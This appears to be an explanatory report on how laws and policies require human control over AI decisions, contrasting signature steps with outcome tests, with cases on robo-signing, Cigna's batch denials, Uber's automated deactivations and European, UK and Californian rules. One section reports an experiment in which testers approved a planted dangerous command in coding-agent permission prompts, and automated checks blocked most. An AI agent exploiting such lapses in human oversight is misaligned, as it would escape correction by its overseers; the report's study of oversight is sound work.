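# Procedural and outcome-based requirements for human control over AI decisions

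## Two ways to require human control

Public agencies, hospitals and armed forces use AI systems to make or recommend decisions. Laws, contracts and company policies often require people to keep control over the result, and they do this in two broad ways. A procedural requirement specifies a step that must happen, such as a signature, an approval or a review. An outcome requirement is that people actually control the decision, however the organisation achieves this. The two can sound alike, and many rules mix them, but an organisation can satisfy either one while failing the other.

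Take a benefits office in which an AI system reads claims for public support and sends one officer 240 recommended refusals a day. The officer is the reviewer, the person who must approve or check what the system recommends, or who may change it. Six hours are available for the work, which is 360 minutes, or 90 seconds a file. Five per cent of the recommendations are wrong. So on an ordinary day 12 of the 240 claimants stand to lose money that the law owes them, and nobody in the office knows in advance which 12. Someone drafting rules for this office might write either of these clauses:

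> An officer must sign each refusal.

> Officers must be able to detect and reverse wrongful refusals.

The signature clause forbids only sending out unsigned refusals. An officer who spends two seconds on each signature, and so finishes the day's files in eight minutes, complies in full. So does an officer who signs without being able to open the claimant's papers, or one whose manager punishes anybody who withholds a signature. The clause therefore permits rubber-stamping, which means approving the system's output without forming one's own judgement. It also prohibits some arrangements that might protect claimants well. For example, an office would break the clause if it sent refusals out automatically, even if a small team examined the doubtful ones and corrected the mistakes before the next payment date.

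The detect-and-reverse clause permits the small team. It also permits signatures, spot checks or a second system that flags odd files, provided they work. It rules out an office whose officers cannot see the evidence, or whose software cannot reopen a refused claim, however many signatures the office collects. It leaves open how much ability is enough, including whether officers must be able to find all 12 wrongful refusals or only six, and whether they must be able to do so within a day or within a year. The signature clause raises no such questions, which is a good part of its appeal to whoever has to check compliance.

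### Wall thickness and fire resistance

Writers of building codes have faced this choice for much longer. The National Bureau of Standards' *American Standard Building Code Requirements for Masonry* (1944) generally required solid load-bearing walls to be at least 12 inches thick for the top 35 feet, and 4 inches thicker for each further 35 feet, or part of it, below that. The bottom of an 80-foot wall therefore had to be at least 20 inches thick, which an inspector could check with a tape measure.

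By contrast, *Fire-Resistance-Rated Construction*, a chapter of the Massachusetts building code, rates a wall by how long it can confine a fire, keep doing its structural job, or both. A standard fire test normally establishes the rating. As far as the rating is concerned, a builder who needs a two-hour wall may choose how to achieve it.

In *Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash (2003) call a rule that prescribes the means a design standard, and a rule that specifies the result but leaves the means to the regulated party a performance standard. They trace performance standards back to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder to "make the walls solid". The same distinction applies to human control over AI decisions. An organisation meets a procedural requirement when a stated step occurs, and an outcome requirement when human control exists, or when someone shows that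 it exists, whatever steps produced it.

Building codes also connect the two forms, though the analogy with human control starts to weaken here. A table in the Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Clay brick and tile masonry* gives the equivalent thickness that solid clay brick needs to resist fire, which is 2.7 inches for one hour and 6.0 inches for four. A builder who follows the table is meeting a prescribed dimension, but that dimension reliably provides the required fire resistance because the method behind it is based on fire tests. The 1944 code also allowed outcomes to substitute for prescribed methods, letting builders depart from its listed methods if they demonstrated stability, durability and fire resistance to the building official.

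Drafters use a signature as a proxy for control, much as builders use a wall's thickness in inches as a proxy for the hours it can resist fire, but drafters have no table relating the two. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) identify the lack of standards that auditors could easily turn into tests as one of the main obstacles to checking human oversight. Until someone establishes how much control a given step tends to produce, requiring it guarantees only that the step is taken.

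A rule's wording alone does not determine which form it takes. *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, quotes the US Office of Management and Budget as objecting to the label "performance standard" where "there is only one feasible way to meet it". The same objection applies to a clause under which officers "must have the ability to reverse a refusal by means of the red button on the case screen", because it is worded as a requirement for an ability but allows only one way to provide it.

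### Control is not accuracy

"Outcome" here means the state of human control, not the quality of the decisions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) choose a reasonable but different target, judging the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Coglianese and Nash draw a similar line between rules that limit what a factory discharges and rules that directly target the water quality those limits are meant to protect. Requiring human control is like limiting discharges. Better decisions are one reason for wanting human control, but they may not follow from it.

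The benefits office shows how the two requirements can diverge. An officer who signs every refusal unread gets 228 of 240 files right, or 95%, because the system's recommendation is correct in those files. A conscientious officer sometimes overrides the system, which means making a decision that departs from its recommendation. This officer overrides 9 of the 12 wrong recommendations, a hit rate of 75%, but also 12 of the 228 correct ones, a false override rate of about 5%. That leaves 3 wrongful refusals and adds 12 new mistakes, so the officer gets 225 files right, just under 94%.

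By accuracy the unread signatures win. Yet only the conscientious officer has any control over who gets paid. An accuracy rule would favour the first officer, and an office with no officers at all could meet it too, so whatever its merits it is not a requirement of human control. (The 12 new mistakes are wrongful payments, which many people would mind less than wrongful refusals. That is a judgement about the stakes, and a bare accuracy figure leaves it out.)

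### Being able to catch errors, and catching them

The words "be able to" in the detect-and-reverse clause matter because outcome requirements can demand either capacity or demonstrated performance. Some require only that the reviewer could explain or reverse the decision, while others require a record proving that the reviewer does catch errors. An officer who could find most of the wrongful refusals but in practice signs everything in eight minutes satisfies a capacity requirement but fails a performance one.

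*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four conditions, taken from earlier work, that a person must meet to be an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In the office, causal power means that reversing a decision changes the payment. Epistemic access means that the officer can learn enough about the file and the system's weak spots to tell when a reversal is due. The officer with 90 seconds per file may have ample causal power but very little epistemic access. A clause that mentions only the power to reverse would leave out this second part of the officer's capacity.

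The methods of proof also differ. Langer and colleagues describe a range of possible compliance checks, from a checklist to an empirical test. The checklist includes items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has had adequate training. In the empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but oversight can pass it without working. A stop button, for example, is weak evidence of capacity because its presence doesn't show whether anyone would know when to press it. The empirical test gives direct evidence, but it takes money and expertise, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another.

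Performance is not always a better test than capacity, because some controls exist for events that have not happened yet. An office that has never had a serious system failure has no record of stopping one, so a drafter may have to accept proof that the office could stop one, perhaps through a drill.

### Precise rules and open standards

Whether a rule is procedural or outcome-based is separate from whether it is precise or flexible, though people often treat "procedural" as if it meant "precise" and "outcome-based" as if it meant "flexible". Coglianese and Nash give the example of a rule about plants growing beside a railway. It might require that the vegetation not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, or that it stay at least three feet from the track. Both versions state a result and let the railway choose how to clear the vegetation. An inspector can check the three-foot rule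 by measuring, but has to judge whether vegetation is a fire hazard. Rules about human control differ in the same way.

| | Precise rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedural requirement** | "A named officer signs" | "Meaningful review" |
| **Outcome requirement** | "Reviewers catch nine of ten planted errors" | "Effective oversight" |

"A named officer signs" adds a name to the signature clause, and a clerk can verify it from the file. "Meaningful review" still requires a step, but someone has to decide afterwards whether the review was good enough. The adjective moves the rule towards the bottom row, and how far depends on who interprets it. "Effective oversight" specifies no step. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, is close to this cell.

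Drafters tend to overlook the remaining cell, which contains precise requirements for what reviewers achieve. For example, a rule could require reviewers to catch nine out of ten planted errors, which are cases mixed in with the ordinary files whose recommendations the tester knows to be wrong. This is as precise as requiring a signature. If officers caught real errors at the same rate, about 11 of the day's 12 wrongful refusals would come to light. But an officer who overrides every recommendation catches all ten planted errors, so officers could meet the requirement without reading a file unless the rule also limits false overrides.

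Keeping the two distinctions separate helps identify what a complaint is about. "This is a box-ticking exercise" may mean that the rule requires the wrong thing, a step instead of control, or that the rule is so exact that people follow its wording and stop thinking. Replacing "a named officer signs" with "meaningful review" addresses only the second complaint.

### In the loop, on the loop, and automation bias

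Policy documents frequently just promise "a human in the loop", which describes a person's position in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the phrase causally: a person is in the loop when the process can produce no effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop when decisions take effect by default but the person can stop or change them. In the benefits office, the officer is in the loop if a refusal waits for their signature, and on the loop if it goes out at five o'clock unless they block it.

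Neither position amounts to control. Baum and Laux observe that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, but does so without real judgement, is in the loop and still oversees nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates in-the-loop control as the strongest arrangement but also the slowest, and one that decays into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the metaphor for deployed decision systems because it hides what the person does and whether that has any effect. The phrase gives almost no information about how much control people have, but dropping it may go too far, since the gate and the switch are different arrangements and a drafter has to choose between them.

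Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad guidance. Unlike rubber-stamping, automation bias can affect a reviewer who is examining the case closely. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The results show that expertise reduces the effect but does not remove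 it, though the figures do not carry over directly to a clinic because the researchers simulated the product and made 12 of its last 40 suggestions wrong.

Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. At the benefits office, 19 in 20 recommendations are right, so an officer working at an even pace sees a wrong one about every half hour. People can also wrongly reject a system's output, which is called algorithm aversion. By Kahn and colleagues' account, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. A rule that only pushed reviewers to disagree more often would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

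### Three questions for any formulation

Three questions apply to a rule in any cell of the table: how easily an organisation can fake compliance, whether anyone can measure compliance, and whether the rule leaves people with real authority.

Faking compliance means producing the evidence a rule requires without exercising the control that the evidence is meant to show. Under the signature clause, this takes an officer eight minutes a day. Faking compliance with the planted-error rule takes more effort, but a manager can still do it by telling officers which files are planted.

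Coglianese and Nash argue that performance standards in general depend on regulators' ability to specify, measure and monitor performance, and that reliable information may be hard or impossible to get. Signatures are easy to count, but wrongful refusals that an officer missed are harder to count because they look exactly like correct refusals in the records. To measure how many were missed, someone would have to review the files again or plant errors whose right answers are known.

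Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over it, whoever holds that right. The officer who signs has formal authority over all 240 refusals. If 90 seconds allow only a glance at the system's summary, the people who configured the system and set the officer's quota hold most of the real authority. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control in such cases, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it. A good test score does not by itself show that officers have real authority. Even if they spot nine planted errors in ten, a supervisor still decides who gets paid if every override needs the supervisor's permission.

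## Requiring a signature or an approval

The simplest procedural requirement is a bare step, in which someone must sign the refusal or click "approve" but the rule doesn't require them to read or consider anything first. Examples include the benefits office's signature clause and a company policy that a human must approve each action an AI agent takes.

A signature can do four things. It can name a responsible person, so that a claimant or a court knows whom to ask about the decision. It can record that someone approved the refusal of a claim, and when. It can delay the refusal until a person gets to the file. It can also give that person a chance to withhold approval. The first two help people after the decision, but only the last two can stop a wrongful refusal from going out. They are also the easiest for a signer to reduce to a formality.

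### Three signers

Suppose the office has three officers, each with 240 files a day. The first signs them all unread in eight minutes, pausing for two seconds on each. Every decision still has a name and a record attached, and the officer still has a limited chance to refuse. If a colleague mentions at lunch that the system has started rejecting everyone with a hyphenated surname, this officer can stop signing that afternoon. In an office without signatures, somebody would first have to find out who is allowed to switch the system off.

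The second officer reads every file for 90 seconds and always agrees. The officer forms a judgement each time, so this isn't rubber-stamping, and agreement on any single file is no cause for concern. But over 20 working days the officer receives about 240 wrong recommendations and stops none of them. Perhaps 90 seconds is too short, or the errors aren't visible in the file, or the officer has come to trust the system too much. The signatures look the same as the first officer's, and the outcomes for claimants are no better.

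The third officer never touches most files. At five o'clock the software enters the officer's approval on every refusal that the officer hasn't blocked. This arrangement may give the longest pause of the three, and the officer can block a refusal at any time before five. But the name and the record are misleading, because the file shows an approval that nobody gave. The officer has moved from in the loop to on the loop, although the paperwork is still that of the stricter arrangement.

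Whether the timer breaks the rule depends on the rule's wording. "An officer must sign each refusal" requires a person to act, so a timer should not satisfy it. "Each refusal must carry an officer's approval" is loose enough that a timer could satisfy it. A drafter can rule out the timer by requiring the named officer to act on each file. But as long as the rule requires only a step, no similar change in wording will distinguish the first officer from the second.

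*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles blog, 2026) recounts a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon told the US National Labor Relations Board that the company's system automatically generated productivity warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone and said that supervisors could override the process. This reply establishes that supervisors could refuse the system's decisions, but not how often they did.

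### Robo-signed affidavits

US mortgage companies turned signing into a formality on a large scale without using AI. In many states a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home, and it usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who claims personal knowledge of the loan records. In 2010 the public learned that employees at several large companies had been signing these affidavits in bulk, a practice that became known as robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or about one a minute if he did nothing else at work. The companies generally called the faults procedural and maintained that the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments.

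In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. Its new standards required signers of affidavits to have personal knowledge of what they swore to. The standards also barred volume-based pay that encouraged undue haste, which suggests that the negotiators blamed pay incentives as well as the signers' carelessness.

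An affidavit has an advantage over the benefits officer's signature because it includes a claim that the signer knows the facts. An employee who signed one without reading it was therefore making a false statement to a court, whereas an officer who signs without reading hasn't lied. The affidavits also showed homeowners' lawyers whom to question under oath, and that questioning helped to expose the practice.

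### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna, a large US health insurer, used software to compare the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis codes that the company accepted for it, in a process called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"). In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, used internal documents and accounts from former employees to report that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 mismatched requests for payment over two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total.

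In many states, insurance rules require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine patient records and use medical expertise. But a former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit." They also saw a spreadsheet showing that one Cigna medical director had rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would take roughly 40 hours at the average pace of about 1.2 seconds per claim. If the reporting is right, Cigna treated a required review as if it only required a signature.

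Under the older process, a nurse screened a claim and a doctor reviewed it before Cigna denied it. Former executives said this could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. The review requirement therefore protected patients even when no doctor reviewed their claims, until batch signing removed that protection. Before Cigna added one nerve test to the PxDx list, its officials estimated that doing so would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is around $135 a claim, less than the reported cost of denying one under the older process.

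Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a July press release, Cigna (2023) called PxDx a simple process for speeding up payments to clinicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer statement, Cigna put the number at about 50 tests and procedures. It said that 94% of the claims in the process are paid automatically, that medical directors review the mismatches, and that the software matches codes without using algorithms or AI. Patients have already been treated by then, and a physician can resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

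The 94% figure is relevant to how much harm PxDx does but not to the complaint about time, because the 1.2 seconds is an average for the claims that doctors denied. Whether code-matching counts as AI also matters little, because a doctor who approves a computer's list without reading it has the same amount of control whatever produced the list.

Policyholders sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because the plaintiffs themselves alleged that doctors were using the tool to deny claims. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge held that a plan requiring a medical director's determination does not let an algorithm decide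 "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that Cigna's interpretation conflicted with the plan's plain language even under the standard most favourable to the company.

In the ruling, the judge made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked, because a court at that stage generally takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The judge dismissed the claims for the unpaid benefits themselves and found no genuine dispute that three of the plaintiffs had never had their claims go through PxDx. The claim that Cigna had breached its duties as a plan fiduciary went forward. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their brief for class certification by 29 October.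 A second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

The court's attention to the plans' wording is useful to drafters. The plans promised a determination by a medical director, and a director who only pushes a button has not determined anything. A claimant facing the benefits office would have a harder time making this argument, because the clause there requires only a signature, and the officer has signed.

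### Permission prompts for coding agents

Users of AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a computer, often don't have the queue and monthly scorecard that Cigna's doctors had, and the work at risk may be their own. Even so, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the rate alone is weak evidence that users approve without checking. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Many have also weakened the approval step themselves. At some point, 62% have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

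Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

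The company published these figures to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with the automated check as the default, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. The testers were also working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, and might have been more careful with their own. This matters less for the fall from 17% to 5%, since the setting was equally artificial at the start and end of the session. Each extra prompt seems to make the next one less effective as a check.

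A rule that a human must approve every command would forbid Anthropic's new default. On these figures, the rule would reduce safety, because the automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. Dropping the prompts leaves most refusals to software, which is reasonable because users refused very few commands, but it does not give users more control. Given the 39% rejection rate for plans, another option is to ask people for fewer approvals, each covering something large enough to think about, such as a plan. Some of those rejections may be matters of taste, though, and the figure doesn't show how many bad plans users approved.

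### Quasi-automation

In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner named the general pattern quasi-automation, defined in a quotation from SmarterArticles as including humans "as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise completely automated decision process. The officer who signs without reading fits this definition exactly, but the officer who reads and always agrees does not, even though the claimants might never notice the difference. The timer is closer to plain automation with a false record attached.

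Wagner's concern was partly legal. Rules written for purely automated decisions may stop applying once a person approves the output, however little that person does. In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. If the benefits office sent out refusals without an officer, it would have to justify doing so under that article. By paying someone to sign them for eight minutes a day, it could claim that the article no longer applies. If that claim succeeded, claimants would be worse off than with no signature, because they would lose a legal protection and get no review in exchange. The outcome depends on whether courts examine what the officer does before signing.

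### The case for the bare step

A drafter may still have good reasons to require a signature. Compliance is easy to verify, and a single unsigned refusal proves a breach, regardless of how good the missing review would have been.

In the largest recent example, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber on 21 August 2026 over the automated deactivation of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Software had suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud and removed drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. The French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) cites a "complete absence of human intervention" as the ground for treating these as automated decisions. The Dutch authority found that there was no human reviewer, so it did not need to assess a reviewer's training, workload or independence. The trade publication PPC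 Land quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human being should have looked at the decisions first.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. According to Sterling's Reuters article, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It denied ever automating permanent deactivations and said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

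In its reported reply, Uber defends the temporary suspensions on how long they lasted and does not claim that a person approved each one. On the permanent deactivations, the parties disagree about whether a person acted at all, which records and witnesses can settle. Such cases can still take years. The drivers' complaint reached CNIL in 2020, and the fine followed six years later. Besides the missing human step, the authority found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, PPC Land reports. The authority's published summary doesn't divide the fine between the two findings.

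At the benefits office's rate of 90 seconds a file, one person at Uber could have gone through all 126 of the 2021 cases in just over three hours. This is an argument for requiring the bare step, because a company has little excuse for breaking a rule that is so easy to follow. It is also a weakness, because a company that wanted only to avoid the fine could have hired someone to click through the cases without considering them.

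A signature can provide useful evidence even when the signer did not review the file. The monthly totals for each doctor helped reporters reconstruct how PxDx worked, and former signers could describe it firsthand. A drafter can secure more evidence with almost no extra effort by requiring the software to log when each file was opened and when it was signed. The log would distinguish the first officer in the benefits office from the second, which the signature alone cannot do. However, someone determined to sign without reviewing could leave files open on the screen, and signers may be blamed for what is the fault of whoever set the quota.

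Once a decision process includes a human step, disputes shift to how much the human contributed. In an earlier case against Uber, drivers whose accounts the company had closed over alleged fraud sought information about the automated decisions behind the closures. Their right to that information depended partly on whether the decisions were automated in the legal sense. Uber said that specially trained staff had reviewed the flagged accounts. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than symbolic.

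Uber still maintained that human teams had carried out the reviews. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found that the company had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The two courts that disagreed over the reviewers differed on how much Uber had to prove about what those people did, not on whether it employed any. A rule that requires only a signature gives a judge no basis for deciding that question.

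## Requiring a review that meets stated conditions

Lawmakers who want more than a signature have mostly kept the human step and attached conditions to it. An officer in the benefits office must still act on each refusal, but the act counts as a review only if the officer has enough information, time, competence, independence and authority. Each condition rules out a different way of signing without reviewing. An officer who can't open the claimant's papers lacks information, and one with six hours to review 240 files probably lacks time. An officer who doesn't know that the system treats a blank income field as a false declaration lacks competence. If the manager docks pay for overrides, the officer lacks independence, and if every override needs a supervisor's approval, the officer lacks authority.

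A serious shortage of one of these conditions can cancel the rest, so a review can't be judged by adding up how well it meets each one. For example, a well-trained officer with full access and full authority still can't review a decision in two seconds.

Several of the rules below define what counts as a real review but don't require anyone to carry one out. They are meant to stop organisations from using quasi-automation to escape the rules on fully automated decisions.

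### The European ban on token gestures

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article doesn't define how much a person must do before a decision stops being solely automated. European data protection regulators tried to clarify this in guidelines quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer also needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

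Under the guidelines, for example, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. "Actual influence" could mean that the reviewer sometimes changes a result, or only that the reviewer could have changed one. The benefits officer who reads every file for 90 seconds and always agrees has influence only in the second sense. The first reading is stricter and closer to an outcome requirement, but it would be unfair to a reviewer who changed nothing in a week when the system was always right.

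The Dutch Data Protection Authority published more detailed final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The guidance requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, and covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. The Dutch government's summary, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025), describes the aim as intervention that serves a practical purpose and is not "merely symbolic".

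The authority's consultation draft from March 2025 illustrates these headings with questions for whoever designs the review, such as whether assessors have more information than the algorithm and how they can go against it. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues, and the assessor notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. An assessor who could see only the clock data would have confirmed the flag. In another example, an intermediary handling insurance claims tells its assessors that decisions should not favour the policyholder too often. Those assessors lack independence, even if they have all the information and training they need.

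The draft also has separate headings for workload, routine, and the order in which assessors see the data. Workload matters most in the benefits office, and the other rules in this section hardly mention it. But the Dutch draft is guidance, and the authority states in it that it is not a checklist. An office would not break a rule by answering the draft's questions badly, although a regulator might use the answers to argue that the office's decisions were solely automated.

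### "Meaningful human involvement" in UK law

The UK has put the regulators' word "meaningful" into statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The provision took effect on 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The statute doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.

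The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposed a fuller definition on 31 March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can have an "actual impact on the outcome";
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
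- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision before the organisation acts on it, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. The ICO does not accept occasional spot checks, because they would leave decisions about some people unreviewed.

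This guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). For now the statute binds organisations, and the five criteria show how the ICO intends to interpret it.

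One of the ICO's examples requires fairly little of the reviewer. A clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews "that data" and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although it doesn't require the manager to ask why the employee was late. The warehouse worker with the dentist's appointment might therefore get a warning under the British example but avoid one under the Dutch example.

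The ICO's 2026 criteria also omit a point it made in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. It also wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. Combining the two signs was sensible, since even a perfect officer in the benefits office would agree with 95% of the recommendations. The 2026 list is non-exhaustive, so the ICO could still consider whether reviewers are penalised for overriding the system, but nothing in the five criteria would prompt an employer to check this.

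Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights put more weight on independence in a report of 14 September 2026. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. The committee's report only makes a recommendation to government and does not change the law, but its standard is more demanding than the ICO's. A reviewer who sees the system's answer before opening the file may find it hard to form an independent view. The benefits office could address this by hiding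 the recommendation until the officer has recorded a provisional decision, though this would take some extra time.

### California's test at 90 seconds a file

The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote a shorter test. Its regulations restrict technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules do not apply to a business whose decisions have "human involvement". To meet this test, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision, "review and analyze" the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and have the authority to make or change it based on that analysis.

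The regulations apply to businesses and so wouldn't cover a public benefits office, but their test can easily be applied to one. If the officer has had a day's training and knows what the system's scores mean, that probably satisfies the interpretation requirement, which doesn't depend on the 90 seconds. If the officer can also turn a refusal into a payment without asking anyone, that satisfies the authority requirement.

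The office would struggle to meet the requirement to review and analyse. At 240 words a minute, the officer can read 360 words in 90 seconds, with no time left to think. A file with five pages of letters, payslips and medical notes might run to 2,000 words, which would take more than eight minutes to read. An officer who read files of that length in full would finish 43 a day, and the office would need six officers to do the work one does now.

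The test requires the reviewer to consider other relevant information as well as the system's output, and a summary that the system wrote is part of that output. The office would therefore have a weak argument if it replied that the system's own 300-word summary contains everything relevant and that an officer can read it in 75 seconds. The officer would be using the system's output to check the system.

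So the officer fails the test on any file of ordinary length, though not on every file. If the system refuses a claim because the claimant has died, 20 seconds with the death certificate may be enough. The regulations set no minimum time, so an office could spend less time on simple files and more on the rest. If 150 of the 240 files were that simple, and someone could identify them in advance, the officer could clear them in 50 minutes and spend nearly three and a half minutes on each of the others. That still isn't enough for a 2,000-word file, but it is better than spending 90 seconds on every file.

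Passing the test wouldn't show that officers catch errors, because six officers could read every page between them and still agree with all 12 wrong recommendations.

### Corroboration under SB 947

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee, and one that relies primarily on the system's output must "direct a human to corroborate the decision" (enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947*, 2026).

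Corroborating a decision means finding support for it, so the value of the review depends on which sources the reviewer may use. The reviewer can use the data "collected or used to produce" the output, or other relevant information such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews. As worded, the requirement apparently lets the reviewer check the output against only the data that produced it. If a badge reader's clock runs ten minutes fast, the software will flag punctual employees as late, and a reviewer who checks the badge log will see the same wrong times.

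The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), a bill analysis from June, describes a stricter earlier version that required a human reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The legislature removed the investigation requirement before passing the bill. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. Reviewing these sources is good practice, but the advice overstates the duty, since the enacted text lists them only as examples of what supporting information "may include".

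The word "corroborate" could also lead reviewers to look for support for the output instead of mistakes in it. Reviewers who look for support tend to find it, especially in a long personnel file, and may not make the checks that could reveal a mistake, such as calling the dentist. The act partly corrects for this by barring the employer from using the output to make the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading".

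That last provision gives reviewers more power than the other tests do. The ICO and the Californian privacy agency require the reviewer to have authority, but an employer can grant that authority in a job description and then give a reviewer who uses it a poor performance review. Under SB 947, the employer cannot use the output if the reviewer rejects it, even if a senior manager disagrees. The employer could still dismiss the employee on other evidence, or choose a reviewer who never rejects the output. The act sets no conditions for the reviewer's training, time or independence.

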